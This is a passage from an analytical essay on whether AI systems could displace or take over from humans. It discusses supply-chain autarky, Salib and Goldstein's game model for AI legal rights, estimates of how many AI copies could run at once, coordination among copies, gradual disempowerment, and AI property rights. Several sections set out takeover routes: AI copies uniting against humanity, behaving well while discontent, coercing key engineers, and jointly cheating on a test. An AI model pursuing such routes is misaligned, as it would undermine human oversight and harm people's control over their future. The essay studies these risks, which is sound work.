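People have a similar partnership with the greater honeyguide, a wild African bird that eats beeswax. The bird leads people to a bees' nest, and they break it open, take the honey and leave the wax. Claire Spottiswoode and colleagues (2016) found that honey hunters in Mozambique had a 54 per cent chance of finding a nest this way when they used a traditional call, compared with 17 per cent when they used other sounds. So a little communication can make trade with an animal possible, as Grace supposed. But in some places where people can now buy sugar, they have stopped following the birds,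 and the birds have mostly stopped guiding them.

Being useful to a stronger species can also keep a population large while its members live poorly. More than 20 billion chickens are alive at any time because people raise them for meat and eggs. Some biologists count farming as mutualism because both populations grow, but few people would want an AI to keep humans the way people keep chickens.

### Doing without everybody else

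Honey hunters stopped needing the birds once they could buy sugar, and an AI might similarly find a way to do without people. In November 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how hard that would be. In *Total Nano Domination*, Yudkowsky asked why no company or country had used a lead in computing to take over the world. Part of his answer was that computing relies on too many suppliers. Engelbart could improve his own software, but he still had to get chips from Intel and power from the electric company, and he couldn't make either cheaper.

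Yudkowsky contrasted this with molecular nanotechnology, a hypothetical way of building things atom by atom. A factory of this kind could make solar cells, spare parts and more factories from nearby materials, so that it "swallows its own supply chain". He guessed that even the Soviet Union could not have taken over the world with a modern computer sent back to 1950, because the country had no factories to make more of them. He thought somebody with one nanofactory and a library of designs might have managed it.

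He expected this independence to come gradually. A machine can make 90 or 99 per cent of its own parts and still need one expensive chip from outside. By the time one country had machines that needed nothing from outside, others would have machines nearly as good, and everyone would still have nuclear missiles. His main claim was that races become less stable when the competitors can turn ideas straight into equipment. A better battery in a laboratory now may never reach a factory, but if a rival could fit it to all its weapons in five minutes, it could cause a military crisis.

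Hanson replied with extracts from *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson, 1999), an essay he had written nine years earlier. In it, he argued that people who think about the future expect too much autarky, meaning independence from everyone else. His examples included space colonies, self-sufficient nanofactories and a small group that outgrows the rest of the world through a single technology. He suspected that we make this mistake because we evolved in small tribes that made nearly everything they used. Modern goods contain parts from all over the world because specialists who work near one another improve enough to justify the cost of transport. Small isolated groups are becoming more capable, he wrote, but so are small connected ones, which remain far ahead.

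Hanson accepted that self-sufficiency is physically possible and doubted only that anyone would find it worthwhile. He is surely right about ordinary times, but a party that expects a fight may sacrifice a great deal for independence. When the British blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate in 1914, German chemists scaled up a way of making nitrate from air, and the country could keep producing explosives for four more years. Germany never replaced its food imports, however, and hunger helped to end the war.

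A more serious problem is that Hanson's argument is about one AI cutting itself off from the world economy, and that economy doesn't have to include people. In a comment under his own post, Yudkowsky suggested that several AIs might trade with one another and leave humanity out. As a reader says on *Seq Rerun Dreams of Autarky*, interdependence "doesn't do us any good if we're not part of it". For example, the world economy has become much more interdependent since 1920 without creating more jobs for horses.

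### What AI systems still need people for

At present, machines could not run an economy without people. TSMC makes most of the advanced chips for AI, mainly in Taiwan. It relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML knows how to build, and ASML buys from about 5,000 suppliers. People also operate the power stations and own the computers and bank accounts. Salib and Goldstein add that people are still much better than machines at most work with awkward physical objects, such as folding laundry, although they don't expect this to last very long.

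Data centres also need repairs. Meta reported in 2024 that training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 processors was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, mostly because of faulty hardware. Software restarted the training nearly every time with little human help, but it couldn't replace broken parts.

Faulty processors and their memory caused 220 of the interruptions. If each of these had destroyed a processor and nobody had replaced it, Meta would have lost about 9 per cent of its processors in a year. By that measure, an AI that controlled a data centre could run for quite a while without new chips. If it lost grid power, however, its backup generators would run out of fuel within a few days. People who keep the grid running therefore have more immediate power over AI than people who make its chips.

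People's bargaining power doesn't shrink in proportion to their share of the work. If machines did 99 per cent of the steps in making a chip, the people who did the other 1 per cent could still stop production. But those people might be a few thousand engineers, and an AI that could pay or threaten them would not need anybody else. AI could therefore depend on humans for decades while most humans had nothing it needed.

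### Whether rights for AI would keep the peace

Two parties that would both gain from trade may still fight if neither trusts the other. Salib and Goldstein think the law makes this more likely. An AI system is its owner's property, so it can't enforce a contract, keep what it earns or sue anyone who damages it. They model humans and a moderately powerful AI with its own goals as players in a game, with these payoffs:

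| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. An agreement not to attack wouldn't help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that giving AIs a simple right not to be deleted would be enough. Humans would give something up and get little in return, so an AI would expect them to withdraw the right eventually.

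They propose to give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue, which companies already have. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce. In their model a deal is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 deals each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could get from a surprise attack.

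The model ignores discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just require more deals, but that isn't always true. If each deal is worth *d* times as much as the one before, an endless series of them is worth

3 / (1 − *d*)

This is more than 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. With one deal a day, a party would do better to attack, however long the trading could last, if it discounts the future by more than about 20 per cent a year or sees more than about a 20 per cent chance each year that the arrangement will collapse. Bigger deals would relax the condition, so the exact figure is not reliable, but peace in this model requires a lot of patience and trust.

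Each side also would still attack if it expected the other to attack. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this, but hope that granting AIs rights would signal that humans intend to trade. They cite evidence that trade makes violence less likely. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less conflict between the two groups today, and in an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But Europe's great powers were trading heavily with one another when they went to war in 1914.

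Salib and Goldstein accept that none of this would restrain an AI that had nothing to fear from people and nothing to gain from them. To delay the arrival of such an AI, they would deny AI systems any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. They also suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt an AI more than it hurt people. Unlike Hume's creatures, humans would then have a way to make the stronger party feel their resentment.

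Salib and Goldstein point out that war is wasteful, so both sides could do better by settling. If a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect 40 per cent from fighting and should prefer any agreement that gave it more. But if the AI had a 99 per cent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1 per cent, the AI could expect about 98 per cent from fighting and humans about 1 per cent. A settlement that both sides preferred to war would then leave humans with between 1 and 2 per cent. If the economy had grown a hundredfold, 2 per cent would be twice what humans have today, but the AI would set the terms on which they held it.

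## One AI system, many copies, or all AI together

Salib and Goldstein's game has two players, humans and "the AI". In reality, several companies train rival models, and each model runs as a great many copies at once. Whether all of this counts as one party matters, because the two comparisons answer different questions. The individual comparison concerns whether one AI system could overtake every other agent, including the other AI systems. The species comparison concerns whether AI systems as a group could displace humans. The answers can combine in four ways:

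| | Humans keep control | Humans lose control |
|---|---|---|
| **One AI system overtakes everyone else** | A government builds the strongest AI, which holds down every other system and obeys the government | One company's AI improves itself within weeks, seizes the world's computers and ignores its makers |
| **No AI system gets far ahead** | Thousands of firms rent out AI systems that do what their users ask | Thousands of AI-run firms outbid people for land and electricity, though none of them rules the others |

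The future lies in the bottom row if the individual comparison is right, and in the right-hand column if the species comparison is right. Both comparisons would be right if competing AI-run firms squeezed people out, so an argument against local takeover does not refute the species comparison.

Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that one system overtakes everyone else, and a 90 per cent chance that humans lose control if it does. If no system gets far ahead, the chance that they lose control is 30 per cent. The total chance of losing control is then about 31 per cent, and less than one percentage point of it comes from a single winner. Someone as sceptical of local takeover as Hanson could therefore still have good reason to worry about losing control.

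In the case where a government's AI suppresses all the others, some humans would keep control, but not necessarily most of them. If the AI obeyed five executives instead of a parliament, everyone else might have about as much say as gorillas do now.

### One mind and a hundred thousand people

Grace's point about von Neumann and the Manhattan Project counts against a quick takeover by one system. She writes that anyone who expects an entity somewhat cleverer than one person to produce better weapons is "off by a factor of about a hundred thousand", because the project needed roughly that many people.

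As a rough calculation from her example, 100,000 people working for three years do 300,000 years of work. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, while a machine that never stops runs for 8,760. An AI with the skills of the project's average member, but thinking 100 times as fast, would do the work of about 440 people. It would take nearly 700 years to finish the project, while a million copies would take about six hours.

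The second figure isn't believable, because most of the project's workers built and ran the plants that produced uranium and plutonium, and faster thinking would have done little to speed up construction. But the calculation shows that the number of copies and their speed can matter much more than whether each one is slightly smarter than von Neumann. Grace makes a similar point about AI takeover in general. She thinks AI systems probably couldn't take over the world if together they were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, but probably could if they were as capable as a million human civilisations. She adds that it also matters how much of their thinking serves the AI systems' own goals.

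*Limits to Learning*, an online essay that draws on Henrich's work, gives a different reason to doubt that one system would get far ahead. It argues that useful knowledge comes from trying things and seeing them fail, and that one individual can't try enough things to become much more capable than the surrounding culture. The program AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of human Go in days by playing millions of games against itself. An AI can't practise taking over the world this way, so it would probably have to make some conspicuous mistakes first. The essay compares having an IQ of 200 with having early access to every research paper of the next fifty years, and the papers look like the better choice.

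The argument applies less well to an AI with many copies. If a million copies work at different jobs and their developer trains the next version on what they learned, that version starts with more experience than any person could gather in a lifetime. It will also have learned from a million ordinary mistakes, most of which may not have alarmed anyone.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks one AI system could do what a society did. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) discusses the older scenario in which a small team's AI goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. He doesn't expect this from today's language models. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* describes the AI he has in mind as a "qualitatively different" next generation that works more like a brain. He reasons that human societies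 worked out language, farming and physics without being taught, and that everyone who contributed used much the same learning procedure, the one in the human brain. A machine that ran such a procedure could in principle learn whatever those societies learned.

Human history shows that billions of such learners can do this over thousands of years, but not that one can, and one brain left alone would not have got far. The machine would also have to replace everyone else, by running much faster, forgetting nothing, or working as many copies that pool what they learn. Byrnes and Grace may disagree less than they seem to here, because Grace allows that an entity on the scale of a society could achieve what a society does. They disagree more about how easily one team could build such an entity. Progress in language models is weak evidence about that, since Byrnes expects the breakthrough to come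 from something else.

### Several hundred million copies

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, estimated how many copies of a human-level AI could run at once. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, he imagined a company training the first such system in about 2036. Training a system takes far more computation than running it for a day, so the company could then use the same machines to run a great many copies.

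He assumed that training would take 10^30 arithmetic operations and that one copy would need 10^14 operations a second. The computation used for training could then run the AI for

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

or about 300 million years. That is enough for 300 million copies to run for a year each. Karnofsky compares this with a world working-age population of about 5 billion. His copies would be about 6 per cent of that number, but they wouldn't sleep. If each one worked at human speed day and night, they would do as much as 1.3 billion full-time workers.

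How many copies could run at once depends on how long training took. If the company's machines took a year to train the system, they could run about 300 million copies. If they took only 100 days, they must be faster, and could run more than a billion.

The estimate depends heavily on two uncertain numbers, how much computation it takes to train the AI and how much it takes to run each copy. Karnofsky based both on a report by Ajeya Cotra, who tried to forecast how much computation such an AI would need, but his figure for running a copy is only about a tenth of her central estimate. With her figure, the company could run 30 million copies for a year. If it also trained the AI with a tenth of the computation, it could run 3 million.

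More recent figures are close to the low end of that range. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, expects that the resources used to train a very powerful model could run millions of copies of it. He bases this on the size of the computing clusters that companies, including Anthropic, were planning for about 2027. A reader's comment on *Dario Amodei The Adolescence of Technology* explains that such numbers are lower than some people expect because, if powerful AI arrives soon, companies will have had less time to build chips. They will then be able to run millions of copies, or at most tens of millions.

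But Amodei also expects each copy to work at 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies at 100 times human speed would do as much work as about 440 million full-time employees, or a third of Karnofsky's total. This estimate depends on the task, though. A system that reads 100 times as fast as a lawyer can review a contract faster, but it can't make a jury reach a verdict sooner.

Karnofsky expects the population to grow from there. The copies could earn money to rent more machines, and could also find ways to run more copies on each one. Renting works only while somebody has spare machines. He asks readers to imagine hundreds of millions of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation through the internet. He thinks we would be right to worry about them even if none of them was a genius or could leave the planet.

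### Whether the copies would be on the same side

The people on Karnofsky's imaginary planet want to defeat us because he explicitly supposes that AI systems "for some weird reason" coordinate to overthrow humanity. He therefore estimates how strong a united population of AIs would be, and leaves the question of why it would unite for later essays. He argues that competition between companies would not protect people if the companies' AI systems were willing to work together, because the outcome would then depend on the total resources on each side.

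Copies of one model have the same design and training, but whether they share an aim depends on the kind of goal they have. If two copies play chess against each other and each wants to win, they are opponents. Two copies that advise opposite sides in a lawsuit may be opponents too. Copies would share an aim if they all wanted the same state of the world, such as one with as many computers as possible, regardless of who owned them.

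If copies did have a common aim, they might find it easier than people to act on it. A copy, unlike an officer plotting a coup against a dictator, could guess fairly well what the others would do by considering what it would do itself. Karnofsky compares AI systems to people before a revolution, who may stay quiet for years and then act within days once they think enough others will. If he is right, the AI systems' good behaviour beforehand would be poor evidence that they were content.

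Kokotajlo counts copies of one model as one mind. In an interview introduced by Luisa Rodriguez, he imagines one to five companies, each with one to three top models running as a million copies apiece. He says "basically 10 minds" would then make almost every decision. If he is right to count this way, the comparison to one person in a society fits the copies poorly, because the checks on a person depend on many other people who can refuse to help. Ten parties can also reach an agreement much more easily than ten million.

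Even if each copy counts separately, their number alone wouldn't prevent them from uniting, since tens of millions of people can form a country. But humanity has never formed a single country, and the countries that exist spend a lot of money preparing to fight one another. The history of states suggests that AI systems would be more likely to form several large blocs than one. Some of those blocs might include people.

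Evidence of AI systems working together would answer only part of this question. Suppose hundreds of copies of one company's model, all facing the same test, found a way to exchange messages and cheated together. That would show that copies can organise themselves without being asked. But the test would have given them a common problem to solve, so their cooperation wouldn't show that they had any lasting aim of their own. It also wouldn't show that models from rival companies would cooperate in the same way.

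### Organisations that already outdo any person

A corporation is a more familiar example of many minds acting as one. Grace repeats the argument for AI risk with the word "corporation" in place of "AI system", and most of it still seems to work. Nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the right goals, and corporations should be capable enough to take power from individuals, either quickly or by slowly gathering money and influence. Since most people don't expect corporations to end human control of the world, Grace concludes that the argument proves too much unless its proponents explain what makes AI different.

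She suggests some differences herself. Corporations consist of people, who can restrain them to some extent. Corporations also may not be clever enough to take over, or not coherent enough, since their departments often have different goals. A company whose staff were all copies of one AI model would have no human staff to restrain it, and it might also be clever and coherent enough to take over.

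One corporation did come to rule a large population. The East India Company, a London trading firm with its own army, defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757 and controlled most of India within a century. Its rule ended after many of its Indian soldiers mutinied in 1857 and the British Parliament took away its territories the next year. The case supports Grace's suggestion that the people inside and above a corporation restrain it, although the restraint came too late for many Indians, after a century of company rule. People might lose the restraint from inside if AI did the company's work. If its clerks and soldiers were a million copies of one AI model, they would either all mutiny at once or not mutiny at all.

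### How people could lose with no single winner

Humans displaced gorillas without anyone deciding that they should. Farmers cleared forest to plant crops and loggers cut it for timber, each for their own reasons and often in competition with one another. A stronger group can therefore displace a weaker one without acting as a single agent. This partly answers the objection that rival AI systems wouldn't unite, but people can fight back far better than gorillas can, and a divided opponent is easier to resist.

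The essay *Biological humans and the rising tide of AI* argues that people could lose out in this way, with no single winner. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out a detailed version, in which AI systems improve steadily and need not plot against anyone. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, though nothing guarantees that they will.
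2. People steer these systems partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because none of the systems can work without human labour and thought.
3. If AI does the work instead, people lose the second kind of influence and much of the first.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, such as addictive entertainment, AI will get better at supplying it.
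5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company that has grown rich by replacing workers can spend some of the money on lobbying against laws that protect them.
6. In the end, people can't command resources or influence what happens, and may not even be able to feed themselves.

The first two steps rest on how much the economy now depends on ordinary people. Kulveit and colleagues note that wages have made up around 60 per cent of American national income for more than a century, and that consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of the economy. A café can sell coffee because its customers have money, and most of them have it because somebody needs their work. If AI did that work, the money would go to whoever owned the AI, and firms would start to make what those owners, or the AI systems themselves, bought.

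Companies would have strong reasons to let this happen, even if no manager wants people to lose power. Once AI makes decisions faster and better than people, a firm that makes a person approve every decision will lose customers to one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that wages would give little warning. In their simple model, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks and collapse before it has taken over the last.

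They distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people get richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they can't meet basic needs. Suppose a family's income triples, but AI companies bid up the price of land and electricity tenfold. The family could have a better doctor and unlimited free films but be unable to pay the rent.

Governments also need people less if AI does the work. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that states came to educate and represent their citizens largely because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. A state that could tax AI companies and field robot soldiers would have less reason to listen to anyone else. Oil states provide a partial test of this argument. The rulers of Saudi Arabia and Qatar get much of their revenue from oil and give their citizens little say, although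 many of those citizens live comfortably. Norway struck oil in 1969 and stayed a democracy, which suggests that institutions can survive if they are strong before the money arrives. But even oil states need people to serve in the police, and a state that used AI for policing would not need them.

Gradual loss of control does not fit easily into the usual categories of risk because nobody seizes control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies it as unintentional and as the work of many agents, with no single agent or defining event behind it. This also makes it hard to identify whom to stop.

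### Whether people would let it happen

A society losing its jobs and influence would probably object. Petr Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity* that Kulveit's scenario and others like it leave this out. They include many feedback loops in which one harm worsens another, he says, but none in which a harm provokes people to resist it. He thinks strikes, political movements and outright conflict could slow the process, reverse it or send it in a direction nobody has predicted.

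Jedlička adds that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they take their money out and it does fail, even if its finances were sound. Similarly, the belief that AI is about to take over could cause a social upheaval before any AI is able to take over. He calls this upheaval a social singularity.

This is a fair criticism of how smoothly the scenario runs, but expectations can also help AI replace people. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that students who expect AI to take over a profession will not train for it, and that firms will not train them either. The profession then runs short of people and has to use AI. Conflict does not protect people either, since a government that fears a war is more likely to hand decisions to AI if it thinks its enemy will. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect a less smooth transition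 than Kulveit and colleagues describe, but not to expect that people would end up better off.

Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that people would have to use the state to protect their place in the economy while companies used their growing wealth to influence the state, and that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing this. But people still have most of the power at the start, and it is easier to pass a law while voters and workers still matter.

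### Whether property would protect people

People might not need jobs if they could live off what they own. Salib and Goldstein's case for giving AI systems legal rights relies on those systems still wanting to trade for human labour. Guive Assadi's argument in *The case for AI property rights* would work even if people did nothing useful. He would let AI systems own property so that they had something to lose. If they then took everything from humans, each AI system would have to fear that its own property would be taken next.

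In *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Assadi gives the example of Alaska, where all the property is worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and divide it among themselves, and Alaskans couldn't win a war to stop them. Assadi thinks the other states don't do this because everyone else would realise their own property was no longer safe, and would stop working and investing. He cites Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all the land and factories and industrial output fell by 80 per cent. Russia was also fighting a civil war at the time, so confiscation can't account for the whole fall.

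Daniel Filan, who was interviewing him, objected that AI systems could take property only from those who produce nothing. Useless humans would lose theirs, and any AI that still did useful work would feel safe. Assadi replied that every AI would expect better ones to make it obsolete someday, and so wouldn't want a rule that the obsolete lose their property. This seems right if AI systems expect to be replaced and care about what happens to them afterwards. Filan suspected that owners could upgrade old AI systems more easily than they could upgrade people, in which case the AI systems would have less to fear.

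Majorities have also sometimes taken one group's property without endangering their own. In 1832 Georgia gave Cherokee land to its white citizens by lottery, and six years later the United States army forced most of the remaining Cherokee out. The winners held secure titles, and people went on buying land in Georgia. They didn't fear being next, because everyone could tell which group they belonged to. Assadi could answer that Cherokee land had never been part of Georgia's property market, whereas humans and AI systems might hold shares in the same companies. That would make a seizure more disruptive, but humans and AI systems would be at least as easy to tell apart.

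Owners can also lose power without losing their property. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) points out that if people lived off their investments while AI did the work, humanity would become a kind of aristocracy. Landowning aristocrats ruled most societies before the Industrial Revolution, but within 100 to 200 years they had become a minor force. Countries where they kept the most control tended to stay poor and lose out to others.

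Some aristocrats did very well financially as their class lost power. The Grosvenor family, headed by the Duke of Westminster, still owns about 300 acres of central London. This precedent suggests that humans are more likely to lose control to AI than to lose their comfort. The comparison is limited, though, because the factory owners who displaced the aristocrats were also human, wanted the law to protect land as well as factories, and could marry into aristocratic families.
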